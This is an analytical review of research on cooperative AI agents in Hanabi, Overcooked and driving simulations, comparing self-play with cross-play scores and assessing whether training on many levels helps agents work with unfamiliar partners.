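The averages below come from the scores that Canaan and colleagues published for each pair of programs. They exclude each program's score with its own copy. They also exclude two of the seven programs, one that moves at random and one that is reckless by design, because both score close to zero with almost every partner.

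| Agent | Self-play | Average with competent rule-based programs |
|---|---|---|
| Piers (rules) | 16.9 | 15.9 |
| VDB (rules) | 16.1 | 15.5 |
| IGGI (rules) | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Outer (rules) | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Internal (rules) | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Rainbow 4 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| Rainbow 2 | 19.0 | 6.5 |
| Rainbow 5 | 18.7 | 6.1 |
| Rainbow 3 | 18.1 | 5.6 |
| Rainbow 1 | 17.8 | 5.2 |

The rule-based programs rank in the same order by self-play score as by their scores with one another. The weakest, Internal, even does better with the others than with its own copy. Among the Rainbow agents, the rank correlation is also positive, at 0.7, but five agents are weak evidence, and the one that came last on both measures had trained for the shortest time. Across all ten agents, however, the correlation is −0.62, and the five best at self-play are the five worst partners for the rule-based programs.

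The clash probably comes from how the two groups use hints. The Rainbow agents prefer to hint at playable cards. Three of the programs play a card only when they are certain it is safe, so a hint that merely suggests playing it has no effect. VDB and Piers will play a card with a 60% chance of being playable, and they score best with the Rainbow agents, at around 8 points.

An agent can also be a useful partner despite a low self-play score. Canaan and colleagues trained another Rainbow agent with all seven programs. It averaged 10.38 points with them but only 5.62 with a copy of itself, the only partner in the test it had not trained with.

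### Similarity of play

If conventions explain these results, a measure of how similarly two agents play should predict their score together. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, tested this with 30 Hanabi agents, ten from each of three self-play methods. They ran 10,000 games for each of the 900 possible pairings.

Let *c* be the agent under test, *p* its training partner and *q* its new partner. Their measure is

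similarity = P( q and p choose the same action )

over the situations that arise when *c* plays with *q*. Each agent in the experiment had trained with a copy of itself, so the measure is simply how often the new partner does what the agent's own copy would have done. The correlation between similarity and score was 0.874 for agents trained with independent Q-learning, the lowest of the three methods, and 0.905 for the Simplified Action Decoder, the highest. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounts for roughly 76% to 82% of the variation in scores.

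Similarity can predict success where skill does not because an agent's skill consists partly of learned responses to its partner's moves. The self-play score measures how well those responses work when the moves mean what they meant in training, but not whether a new partner's moves will mean the same thing. In the corridor example, the agents have identical self-play scores, but whether two of them keep to the same side always predicts the result.

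The correlation is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. Thirty of the 900 pairings match an agent with itself, which gives a similarity of 1 by definition and usually a high score. Similarity is also measured from games the pair has already played, when the score is already known, so it helps to explain failures but cannot predict them. Some of the dissimilarity may result from failure, if early mistakes lead the pair into situations where their policies differ more.

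Yu, Qiu and colleagues also used the idea in training. For the last 100 of 500 rounds, they replaced the training partner's action with a random one 20% of the time, so that agents could not rely on their partner acting as an exact copy of themselves. Scores in cross-play with agents trained by the same method rose from 13.55 to 15.72 for independent Q-learning, from 7.70 to 11.38 for a second method and from 14.12 to 14.70 for the Simplified Action Decoder. The random actions also led the agents into more varied situations, so the gains do not prove that conventions alone were the problem.

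Other-Play did worse in these experiments than in its original test. It lowered the cross-play scores of all three methods, including the Simplified Action Decoder's, which fell from 14.12 to 11.35. The 14.12 that this method scored without Other-Play is far above the 2.52 that Hu and colleagues measured. Much of that difference may be because Hu and colleagues mixed four network designs, whereas Yu, Qiu and colleagues varied only the seed. A method's cross-play score is thus less stable than its self-play score.

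### Cars that do as well with strangers

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result in simulated driving. The researchers started with a policy that imitated human drivers in one city and improved it through self-play on a map of another. A car succeeds if it reaches its goal within nine seconds. They trained five seeds for each change of city, saved the policies at many points in training and paired every seed with every other.

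In the move from Boston to Singapore, the most successful policies reached their goals 94.3% of the time both with copies of themselves (self-play) and with cars from other seeds (cross-play). Across three changes of city and 48 saved points in training, the self-play rate ranged from 72% to 94%, but the two rates never differed by more than about half a percentage point. Self-play success therefore predicts cross-play success almost exactly in this setting.

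The five seeds were not fully independent, however. They all started from the same imitation policy, and training penalised them for moving far from it. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues attribute the lack of a gap to this shared starting point. They ran cross-play only on cars that shared it, so the experiment cannot show whether cars trained from scratch would have a gap. The task is also not fully cooperative, because each car receives its own reward for arriving and its own penalties for crashing or leaving the road.

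The cars' success rate fell with another kind of unfamiliar partner, vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys and could not react, but it stayed well above that of the original imitation policy. The researchers attribute the drop to the cars having learned ways of merging and giving way that depended on other drivers responding.

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, by Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), shows how much the gap can vary between similar tasks. They trained teams with five standard methods, mainly for battles in the video game StarCraft II, where the maximum return is 20. They then mixed agents from two methods at a time, in every possible proportion. The table gives the results for two of the methods, QMIX and MAPPO, with cross-play averaged over partners from the other methods.

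| Task | QMIX self-play | QMIX cross-play | MAPPO self-play | MAPPO cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines against 11 | 19.9 | 18.3 | 19.9 | 17.1 |
| 8 marines against 9 | 19.8 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 14.7 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 17.9 | 11.1 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| 3 predators chasing one prey | 23.3 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 3.4 |

With five marines, MAPPO scores higher than QMIX in self-play but lower in cross-play. In the chase, a separate game with its own scoring, QMIX scores more than twice as high as MAPPO in self-play, but their cross-play scores are too close to tell apart.

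The gap in the battles shrinks as the armies grow, possibly because larger teams have more margin for error. Six marines outnumber five by 20%, while eleven outnumber ten by only 10%, so the team of ten can tolerate more confusion. The share of strangers does not explain the trend, since they made up half of the mixed teams on average at every size. The researchers also left out several tasks, including battles of three against three and eight against eight, because separately trained teams showed no significant gap there. They needed tasks with clashing conventions to test their method. That is a reasonable way to choose tasks, but it can make such clashes look more common in published results than they are.

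### Conventions and private information

The size of the gap depends partly on how many incompatible ways there are to play well. The corridor has two. In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards, so a hint could serve as an order to play or discard any one of them, which makes ten possible orders. Assigning one order to each of the five colours gives 10⁵, or 100,000, codes, even without counting hints about rank. Other-Play removes every code that treats the colours differently, which leaves the ten in which a hint about any colour means the same thing. Agents do learn these codes. The worst partner that Hu and colleagues found for their best basic Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

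Hanabi players have private information and depend on their partners' hints, which gives agents a reason to invent such codes. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that performance falls drastically from self-play to cross-play, even in a reduced Hanabi with three colours and three ranks.

*Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studied signalling in a simpler game. Two players each hold five cards, and both can see all ten. Each card has a number and a letter. Only the first player knows which of the second player's cards is the target. The first player shows one of its own cards as a hint, and the second guesses the target. Guessing at random succeeds 28% of the time.

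Agents with five different network designs succeeded between 76% and 87% of the time in self-play. In cross-play, four of the designs managed only 26% to 30%, including the one with the highest self-play score. The fifth, which processed each possible action together with the cards on view, averaged 37% in cross-play, but its agents fell into two groups. One group hinted with the card most like the target, and the other with the card least like it. Strangers from the same group succeeded 77% of the time in the first group and 71% in the second, close to the self-play rates of 82% and 72%. Strangers from different groups almost never succeeded. Both groups were competent, but a pair's success depended on whether the partners had learned the same convention.

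A gap can also arise without private information, as on some Overcooked levels where both players see the whole kitchen. On a road, the map fixes each lane's direction and drivers can see nearby vehicles move, so they have less to settle by private agreement.

Training can produce far fewer conventions than a game allows. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) studied a common training bonus that rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. They proved that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, whatever its starting point, so self-play and cross-play scores are equal. In Hanabi, an ordinary self-play method with an unusually large bonus achieved higher cross-play scores between seeds than any earlier specialised method, including Other-Play.

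This does not work in Yokai, another cooperative game, where a bonus large enough to make all the seeds agree also made them play extremely badly. Forkel and colleagues also describe a small game in which, as with the levers, the agents that do best in self-play do worse with strangers than agents that choose a smaller but safer reward.

### When a self-play score is informative

Self-play scores are most useful for comparing agents that already share conventions, which is why they rank the rule-based Hanabi programs correctly and predict how the cars will do with other seeds. Ma and colleagues' experiment shows the same thing with people. Ten students gave hints, and their success with other students ranged from under 50% to over 90%. Agents that hinted with similar cards, as people do, did much better with the more skilled students than with the less skilled ones. The student's skill made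 less difference for agents with an ordinary network, whose codes were arbitrary.

When agents' conventions conflict, a higher self-play score is weak evidence that an agent will cooperate well with unfamiliar partners, and it may come from more elaborate conventions that other agents don't know. The score is least informative when all the agents are near the maximum. A low score is easier to interpret if the agent trained in self-play, because the agent probably lacks basic skills. If it trained with other partners, it may score low only because it plays badly with copies of itself.

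A researcher who wants to use self-play as an easier substitute for testing with strangers can first run a small cross-play test to check for a gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The test must use the kind of partners the agent will eventually meet. The Rainbow agents showed no gap when paired with one another, but even the best of them lost about 12 points when paired with a competent rule-based program.

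## Where does the claim that generality helps come from?

The claim comes from the first version of *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, which Ruhdorfer and three co-authors posted in June 2024. They listed among its contributions a finding that "as policies become more generally capable, they achieve better zero-shot cooperation". They kept that sentence in the second version, from April 2025, but removed it from the final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. In the final abstract, they conclude instead that current methods fail to produce agents that cope with new kitchens and new partners.

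### Generating kitchens automatically

The benchmark tests agents on the five standard Overcooked levels. Ruhdorfer and colleagues kept those levels out of training, so they needed many other kitchens to train agents on. One kitchen would not have been enough, because an agent they trained only on Counter Circuit scored 128 there and almost nothing on the other levels.

Their generator uses a six-by-nine grid. It places up to 15 walls inside a fixed border, then the two cooks, and then one or two each of the serving areas, onion piles, pots and dish piles. It does not check whether the cooks can make soup, so some kitchens are unsolvable. The generator in *InfiniteKitchen*, a workshop paper on training one agent across many kitchens, produces only solvable ones.

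Choosing which kitchens to train on is itself a research problem. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named it unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The researcher specifies what can vary, and an algorithm picks the training levels. The benchmark compares four such algorithms.

Domain randomisation, the simplest method, draws every kitchen at random, regardless of what the agent can already do. Dennis and colleagues illustrate its weakness with mazes. Blocks scattered at random rarely line up into walls, so an agent trained only among them fails in a real maze.

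Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) also draws kitchens at random, but it stores the ones the agent seems to have most to learn from and returns to them later. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to estimate how much the agent has to learn, which is to subtract the return it now expects on a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. The paper also introduces a robust version of PLR, which the benchmark uses. In this version, the agent learns only from replayed levels, and new levels are only scored. The agent therefore learns from less data, but it did better on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks.

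*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds editing to replay. ACCEL changes a stored level at random and keeps the new version if its score is high enough. In Overcooked, an edit can add or remove a wall, or move a pot, a serving area or a pile of onions or dishes.

PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced, replaces the random generator with a second neural network, the teacher, that learns to design levels. In Overcooked, the teacher places the objects one at a time. PAIRED also trains another agent, called the antagonist, on the same levels. If *c* is the agent under training and *a* is the antagonist, the teacher's reward for designing level *m* is

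regret(m) = S(a, a, m) − S(c, c, m)

The regret is 0 both in an impossible kitchen, where both agents earn 0, and in an easy kitchen where both earn 100. If the antagonist delivers three soups and the agent none, the regret is 60. The teacher therefore gains most from kitchens that the antagonist can solve but the agent cannot. The benchmark uses a variant that compares the returns of two such students.

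### The agents and their test partners

Ruhdorfer and colleagues combined each of the four algorithms with three types of neural network, for twelve combinations. All three networks process the kitchen as a grid, using layers that detect local patterns. The first passes the output of these layers to an LSTM, a standard form of memory. The second also has an LSTM but replaces one layer with a "soft mixture of experts", which blends the outputs of four small subnetworks. The third uses S5, a newer form of memory. Each agent trained in self-play for just under 400 million steps. The two preprints report three seeds per combination, and the journal version reports five.

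For each of the five test levels, the researchers used Fictitious Co-Play to make 24 test partners by training eight agents on that level alone and saving each at 10%, 50% and 100% of its final return. The partners had therefore practised in a kitchen that was new to the agent being tested, and many could make soup there with little help.

### The comparison behind the claim

In the June 2024 version, Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested only four of the twelve combinations with strangers. These were the four algorithms with the mixture-of-experts network. The table gives each one's return on the test levels, first with a copy of itself and then with the 24 partners. Standard deviations are in brackets. The last column is the average of the scores they published for each of the five levels.

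| Agent | With its own copy | With 24 strangers |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 13.34 (5.70) | 29.8 |
| Domain randomisation | 5.22 (7.19) | 21.8 |
| PLR | 0.91 | 19.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.67 | 21.1 |
| Random actions | – | 21.0 |

The agent that did best in new kitchens also did best with new partners, and the four algorithms rank in the same order in both columns, except that PLR and ACCEL swap places. But with only four algorithms, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this closely one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders).

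The trend also depends entirely on PAIRED, which could cook a little. The other three agents barely could, and scored within two points of an agent that pressed buttons at random, so the differences among them carry almost no information. Even the second-best result with copies, from domain randomisation, is unreliable because its standard deviation over three seeds is larger than its mean.

The scores for the separate levels show where PAIRED's advantage came from.

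| Level | PAIRED with its own copy | PAIRED with strangers | Random agent with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 37.0 | 81.9 | 66.0 |
| Coordination Ring | 16.8 | 29.7 | 20.5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 15.6 | 24.5 | 7.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 1.4 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

PAIRED scored higher with strangers than with its own copy on every level, but only because the strangers were better cooks than the copy. The random agent also benefited from better partners. On Cramped Room, its teams averaged more than three soups per episode and met the benchmark's standard for solving a level, more than one soup delivered, in 69% of episodes.

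An agent that never moved scored only 20.7 on Cramped Room, less than a third of the random agent's score, probably because it blocked the small kitchen and, unlike the random agent, never moved out of the way. The score therefore depends partly on not obstructing a partner who is doing the work.

About three quarters of PAIRED's total lead over the random agent came from Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. On these two levels, Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap between self-play and cross-play, because an agent can do well there with any competent partner. On Counter Circuit, where separately trained agents often clash, PAIRED led by about two points. On Forced Coordination it did no better than chance. The lead was thus largest where a newcomer mainly needs to know how to cook, so it is weak evidence of whether PAIRED's agents adapted to the people or programs they worked with.

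### The second version

The April 2025 version of *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* still listed the claim as a contribution, although its abstract states that existing algorithms "fail to produce useful policies" on the benchmark. In this version, the average return of PAIRED's agents when partnered with copies of themselves fell from 13.34 to 9.52, while domain randomisation's was unchanged. Ruhdorfer and colleagues reported that PAIRED's lead over the other algorithms on new levels was statistically significant. However, the lead depended on the network PAIRED's agents used, since they scored below 1 with each of the other two.

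The researchers were more cautious about unfamiliar partners in the text than in their list of contributions. They wrote that agents coordinated better as their performance on new levels improved, but added that PAIRED's agents were often only slightly better than random agents and that the scores came mainly from the expert partners.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tested PAIRED agents with partners trained from different seeds. On Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, an agent sometimes scored higher with a partner from another seed than with a copy of itself. This never happened among agents trained directly on the test levels. The researchers took this as a hint, but not definite evidence, that handling new kitchens and cooperating with unfamiliar partners are connected.

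A simpler explanation is that weak agents do better with strangers who are more skilled. Suppose an agent from one seed delivers two soups with its own copy, and an agent from another seed delivers none. If the two deliver one soup together, the weaker agent has done better with a stranger than with itself, but only because the stranger was more skilled. Differences like this are likely when most agents score near zero and results vary widely between seeds. Agents trained on the test levels are all skilled, so none of them has much to gain from a stronger partner.

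### The journal version

The journal version of *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* used five seeds, and the main result hardly changed. The best method was again PAIRED with the mixture-of-experts network. Its mean return on the test levels was 13.12, or about two soups in every three episodes. Agents with the same network that had trained on those five levels averaged 216.76, or nearly eleven soups per episode. PAIRED's agents solved the test levels in 14.7% of episodes, and the other algorithms rarely solved them.

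Tests with unfamiliar partners now covered two populations of 24, one made with Fictitious Co-Play and the other with Maximum Entropy Population training. The figures are again averages of the published scores for the five levels.

| Agent | Fictitious Co-Play partners | Maximum Entropy partners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test levels | 70.3 | 87.3 |
| PAIRED | 31.2 | 32.1 |
| Domain randomisation | 22.2 | 26.2 |
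| ACCEL | 20.4 | 22.9 |
| PLR | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Random actions | 21.0 | 24.6 |
| No movement | 5.5 | 8.6 |

PAIRED scored highest of the four algorithms with both partner populations, so the original observation held with two more seeds and a second set of partners. But its lead over the random agent was at most half a soup per episode, and at least three quarters of that lead came from the Asymmetric Advantages level. Its results on that level also varied widely. With the Maximum Entropy partners, it averaged 39 points with a standard deviation of 23.

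The top row of the table is more informative than the differences among the four algorithms. The agents trained on the test levels had mastered all five kitchens, yet they earned less than half as much with strangers as with their own copies. A third of each population consisted of agents saved at 10% of their final return, and these weak partners account for some of the loss, but probably not all of it. On Counter Circuit, the score fell from 142 with a copy to 23, or about one soup, with the Fictitious Co-Play partners.

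When paired with copies of themselves, these agents earned about 16 times as much as PAIRED's agents did, but with strangers they earned only two to three times as much. Knowing the kitchen clearly helped them as partners, but it left a large part of the problem unsolved. These results can't settle whether generality helps, because the agents had practised on the test levels.

### Why the agents remained weak

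The training kitchens were part of the problem. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that the algorithms increasingly generated open rooms, where two cooks seldom get in each other's way. They did not generate kitchens that require the cooks to pass items over a counter or circulate round a loop, as several test levels do. Even late in training, none of the algorithms could guarantee a solvable kitchen.

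The best agents did reasonably well in kitchens that resembled their training. In a pool of randomly generated levels, their return ranged from 84.4 on the easiest, an open layout, to zero on the hardest. The hard levels had narrow passages or long distances between the pots and the ingredients. The researchers also considered whether orientation hurt the agents' performance, since mirroring a kitchen changes the overhead grid that the network receives as input. They tested 24 hand-designed circular levels with different symmetries and found little variation, so they rejected that explanation.

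Jiang and colleagues had found that robust PLR outperformed PAIRED in mazes and on racetracks, but PAIRED did better in Overcooked. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest that a random generator struggles when a level works only if many objects are placed correctly relative to one another. Robust PLR selects from the levels such a generator produces, so it can't select a kind of kitchen that the generator almost never makes.

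As a result, the agents had little chance to practise the skills that the harder test levels require. Two cooks in an open room can each make soup alone, so an agent that trains in such rooms may become more general, in the sense that it can cook in more of them, without ever having to hand over an onion or give way in a corridor. Better level generation might therefore raise the scores and also change the relationship between generality and cooperation.

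### What the researchers could fairly infer

The results support the modest conclusion that an agent with some idea how to make soup in a new kitchen is a more useful partner there than one with none. This was worth confirming, because a newcomer with poor skills could have got in an expert's way and made the team worse than a random agent would. On most levels, PAIRED's agents were at least slightly better partners than a random agent.

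The sentence in the first two versions goes further, because "As policies become more generally capable" suggests a relationship that holds over a range of ability. The experiments covered only the bottom of that range, since no agent in the comparison came close to playing well on the test levels with its own copy. They therefore could not test the claim among competent agents, and a floor effect of this kind can make competence and cooperation appear to rise together (see "What could make the link look real when it is not?").

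The agents being compared were also trained by different algorithms, so they differed in more than generality. PAIRED's agents saw different kitchens from the others, in a different order, and might have learned habits that suited these partners for reasons unrelated to how many kitchens they could handle. Comparing many agents trained by the same algorithm, some more general than others, would have separated these possibilities better. The benchmark's data could not support that comparison, because each algorithm had only three to five seeds and most returns were near zero.

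Dropping the claim was therefore reasonable, but the journal version does not refute it. If agents fail in new kitchens even with copies of themselves, their failure with strangers can't show that generality is useless for cooperation. The benchmark's lasting contribution is the test itself, and Zhang and colleagues have since held out the same five levels, along with 100 generated ones. Testing the claim properly requires agents that can already cook in kitchens they have never seen, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues have also retested agents of that kind (see "Does training on many levels help with new partners?").

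## Does training on many levels help with new partners?

Researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind had trained agents to cook in unfamiliar kitchens more than two years before anyone made the claim about generality. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in a journal in 2022, varied the number of training levels and then mixed agents trained on many levels with agents trained on few.

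### From one level to ten thousand

McKee and colleagues used four games. In their version of Overcooked, two cooks make tomato soup, and each sees only the squares near it. In Traffic Navigation, eight players cross a grid to reach their own goals, gaining a point for each arrival and losing one for each collision. Capture the Flag sets two teams of two against each other. In HarvestPatch, a mixed-motive game, six players gather apples for themselves. Apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. The group therefore does best if everyone holds back, but each player gains by taking more.

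For each game, a program generated training sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels, plus 100 separate test levels. The Overcooked program placed counters and equipment at random and kept only kitchens where the players could make and deliver soup. The researchers ran self-play training ten times for each size of training set. In all four games, agents that trained on more levels did better on the test levels. With about 1,000 training levels, the gap between training and test scores almost disappeared. Training scores fell slightly as the number of training levels grew.

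The researchers then paired agents that had trained on different numbers of levels. In held-out Overcooked kitchens, the score rose steadily with the number of levels either partner had trained on and was highest when both had trained on 10,000. Part of this result is trivial, because an agent that has trained in only one kitchen can hardly cook in another.

Testing agents in a kitchen that both partners had trained in removes this problem. Two agents that had trained only in that kitchen worked together fairly well. Pairing one of them with a more broadly trained agent generally gave worse results, even though both knew the kitchen. The best teams had trained on 100 or 1,000 levels, and agents trained on 10,000 levels scored lower.

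There was no such clash in Traffic Navigation. On the shared training level, agents did equally well whatever levels they and the other seven agents had trained on, much like the simulated cars that drove as well with agents from other seeds as with copies of themselves. On held-out levels, an agent earned more reward if it had trained on more levels, and also if the other agents had.

HarvestPatch showed the opposite pattern. In this test, one agent joined a group of five from another population. Newcomers trained on 10,000 levels earned least of all when the other five had trained on a single level, and newcomers trained on one level earned most when the other five had trained on 10,000. Both results held on familiar and held-out levels. Perhaps the broadly trained agents learned to leave apples to regrow and the narrowly trained ones ate them, but the experiment did not test this. Because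 a low individual reward in such a game may be a sign of restraint, HarvestPatch does not count against the claim for agents that share a reward. It does show that generality can leave an agent worse off among less general ones when each collects its own reward.

A separate experiment varied the number of training partners on a single level. Larger populations produced better agents in Overcooked, with most of the gain coming when the population grew from one agent to two, but made no difference in Traffic Navigation or HarvestPatch. Jha and colleagues point out that this work did not compare the benefits of varied levels with those of varied partners or test the agents with people, and they set out to do both.

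### Replacing varied partners with varied levels

Jha and colleagues presented their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, in July 2025. The usual approach trains an agent *c* on one level *m* with many partners *p*, and maximises

J(c) = E_p[ S(c, p, m) ]

where E_p is the average over the partner population. Cross-Environment Cooperation keeps a copy of the agent as its only partner and varies the level instead:

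J(c) = E_m[ S(c, c, m) ]

Nothing in this objective rewards the agent for working with strangers. If it does so anyway, the ability must come from the levels.

The researchers first tried this in a small game called Dual Destination. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid without walls, and two green squares lie at equal distances from both. The players earn 3 points on every step in which they occupy different green squares, and they lose 1 point on every step. A perfect pair loses 3 points in the three steps it takes to reach the squares, then gains 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for a total of 191. Dividing by the 200 points that a pair in place from the start would earn gives a best possible score of 0.955.

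Agents that trained in self-play on this one level failed with unfamiliar partners. In one run, the red player might learn to go up and the blue player down, while another run learned the reverse. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains agents with a population of partners, did better with unfamiliar partners but failed once the squares moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation placed the players and squares at random in every training episode and excluded the original arrangement. Agents from separate runs then scored 0.931 together on that arrangement. Each step of delay lowers a pair's score by 0.015, so they were less than two steps per episode slower than the ideal. On 100 new arrangements, the agents scored 0.966.

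The advantage held when the players could see only the squares next to them. The cross-environment agents scored 0.74 with unfamiliar partners in that version, compared with 0.61 for the population method and 0.03 for self-play. All the agents had an LSTM for memory. Without it, cross-environment training never reached a positive score.

### Kitchens from five floor plans

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that makes only solvable kitchens. It works in five steps:

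1. It picks one of the five standard levels at random and removes everything except the walls and counters.
2. It places an onion pile, a dish pile, a pot and a serving area where a player can reach them, then adds a further set of each wherever there is room.
3. It places the two cooks. If a divider splits the kitchen, one cook goes on each side.
4. It turns half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and surrounds each with extra wall to fill a nine-by-nine grid.
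5. It compares the result with the test levels and starts again if all the equipment is in the same places.

This yields up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The program can run 10 million training steps a minute on one graphics processor, so each agent's 3 billion steps take about five hours at full speed.

The researchers trained six seeds of each method. The three comparison methods, ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and a newer method called E3T, trained separately in each standard kitchen and were tested in the same kitchens. The cross-environment agents had never trained in those exact kitchens, but they averaged 130.5 points in cross-play between seeds, more than any of the other three methods. The researchers also tested every method in 100 new kitchens from the generator. The cross-environment agents scored far higher than the others there, and Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero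 in every kitchen.

Cross-play scores in the standard kitchens kept rising until training stopped. They rose quickly in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where the cooks have little space and few options, and more slowly in Counter Circuit, which allows more workable routines. This fits the claim that cooperation improves as agents become more general, but the agents were also becoming better cooks. Rising scores with strangers would be evidence of better cooperation only if the agents' scores with copies of themselves rose more slowly on the same held-out levels.

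The comparison with the other three methods is more informative because their agents had practised in the test kitchens for 3 billion steps. Those agents are unlikely to have done worse simply because they could not cook there. Something about training in a single kitchen made them worse partners, and training in many kitchens avoided at least part of that problem.

### What fine-tuning gained and lost

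The cross-environment agents were at a disadvantage in the standard kitchens because they hadn't trained in them, so Jha and colleagues also made fine-tuned versions. They gave each copy of a trained agent another 100 million steps of self-play in one standard kitchen. This extra practice, a thirtieth of the original training, substantially raised cross-play scores in the standard kitchens. But in the 100 generated kitchens, the fine-tuned agents averaged only 41.7 points, less than before fine-tuning.

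The fine-tuned agents were therefore less general but better partners in the kitchen where they had practised. Familiarity with the kitchen evidently affects how well an agent works with strangers, because if only general competence mattered, fine-tuning should have made the agents worse partners everywhere. Yet the fine-tuned agents also outscored agents that had trained in that kitchen from the beginning, so broad training gave them an advantage that narrow practice did not provide or quickly erase.

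### Partners from other methods

Cross-environment agents from different seeds can score well together without being able to adapt, for instance if they all happen to walk clockwise. To check for this, Jha and colleagues paired agents from each method with agents from every other method. In the standard kitchens, the cross-environment agents worked with agents from other methods about as well as population-trained agents did, even though they had never seen those kitchens or trained with anyone but themselves. This result is good, but weaker than their lead in cross-play between seeds.

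The researchers then used the table of scores to simulate a population of designers who switch to whichever training method pays best. Let xᵢ be the share of designers who use method i, fᵢ the average score of that method with partners drawn from the current mix, and f̄ the average over all methods. Each share then changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄)

so methods that score above average spread. In both the standard and the generated kitchens, the population moved towards Cross-Environment Cooperation or its fine-tuned version, which the researchers take as evidence that these agents cope with many kinds of partner.

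This analysis gives less information about strangers than it seems to. Suppose half the designers use method A and half use method B. Two agents from A score 130 together, two from B score 100, and a mixed pair scores 40. Method A then averages 85 and method B averages 70, so A spreads. If mixed pairs scored 90 instead, the averages would be 110 and 95, and A's lead would still be 15. Partners share their reward, so a mixed pair's score counts equally for both methods and cancels out. The cancellation is incomplete with more than two methods or unequal shares of designers, but a method can still win largely because its agents do well with one another. In the generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods were bound to lose because their agents could not cook there at all.

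### A study with 80 people

The strongest competitor in the study with people was E3T, which Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, designed to avoid the cost of a partner population. The agent trains with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random actions:

partner = ε · (random policy) + (1 − ε) · (own policy)

E3T trains an agent with a copy of itself that takes random actions a fraction ε of the time. The partner's skill comes from the copied policy, so a larger ε makes it less predictable but also less competent. Jha and colleagues set ε to about a half. E3T also has a small network that predicts the partner's next action from its recent ones, and the agent uses the prediction to choose its own action. Yu, Qiu and colleagues found that random actions by the partner also raised cross-play scores in Hanabi.

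Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people online. Forty played in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring, the two standard kitchens that the researchers considered hardest. Each person played rounds of 200 steps with agents from the different methods, in random order and with a new seed each time. After each round, they answered seven questions about the agent, including how well it adapted and how frustrating it was.

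Teams with E3T agents scored highest. Both versions of the cross-environment agents came next, ahead of self-play and Fictitious Co-Play. E3T agents had the advantage of training in the study's kitchens, whereas the original cross-environment agents were new to both the kitchen and the person. When the researchers tested self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents in a kitchen they had not trained in, those agents failed, and people found them the most frustrating.

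People rated the cross-environment agents the most adaptable, consistent and enjoyable, and the least frustrating. The fine-tuned version's lead over E3T was statistically significant. Answers to the seven questions were correlated, with an internal consistency of 0.87 out of a maximum of 1, so they may mostly reflect one overall impression of the agent.

The cross-environment agents also bumped into people less often than any of the other agents did. Jha and colleagues suggest that they had learned to keep out of the way, which is useful in any kitchen and with any partner, and that they earned less than E3T because they adapted to people who were playing inefficiently. Both explanations are plausible, but an agent that often gives way, or simply does less, would also collide less, earn less and annoy people less. To distinguish adapting from giving way, researchers would need to measure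 how the agent's play changes when its partner's does, for example by using the partner swaps that Hedayatian and colleagues used.

### Were the test kitchens really new?

The generator copies its walls from the five test levels. Ruhdorfer and colleagues object to this in the journal version of *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, arguing that Jha and colleagues trained on variations of known test levels and so had access to the test conditions in advance. The duplicate check rejects a kitchen only if all its equipment matches a test level. A training kitchen can therefore have the same walls as Counter Circuit and differ only in the position of a few objects. The 100 generated test kitchens also use these five floor plans.

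Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained the cross-environment agents and tested them on 32 other levels, most of them mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a simple square kitchen. The retrained agents had an average return of 0.46, or about one soup in every 43 episodes. The PAIRED-trained agents from the group's own benchmark averaged 19.9 on the same levels, or about one soup per episode.

Jha and colleagues criticized the benchmark's first version because its generator can produce unsolvable kitchens. Ruhdorfer and colleagues acknowledge this in the journal version and estimate that about a quarter of the randomly generated training kitchens have no solution.

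| | Cross-Environment Cooperation | PAIRED agents in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Walls in training | Copied from the five standard levels | Up to 15, placed anywhere inside a fixed border |
| Are all training kitchens solvable? | Yes | No |
| Training steps per agent | 3 billion | About 400 million |
| Return on the five standard levels | 130.5 (with strangers) | 13.1 (with copies) |
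| Return on the 32 other levels | 0.46 | 19.9 |

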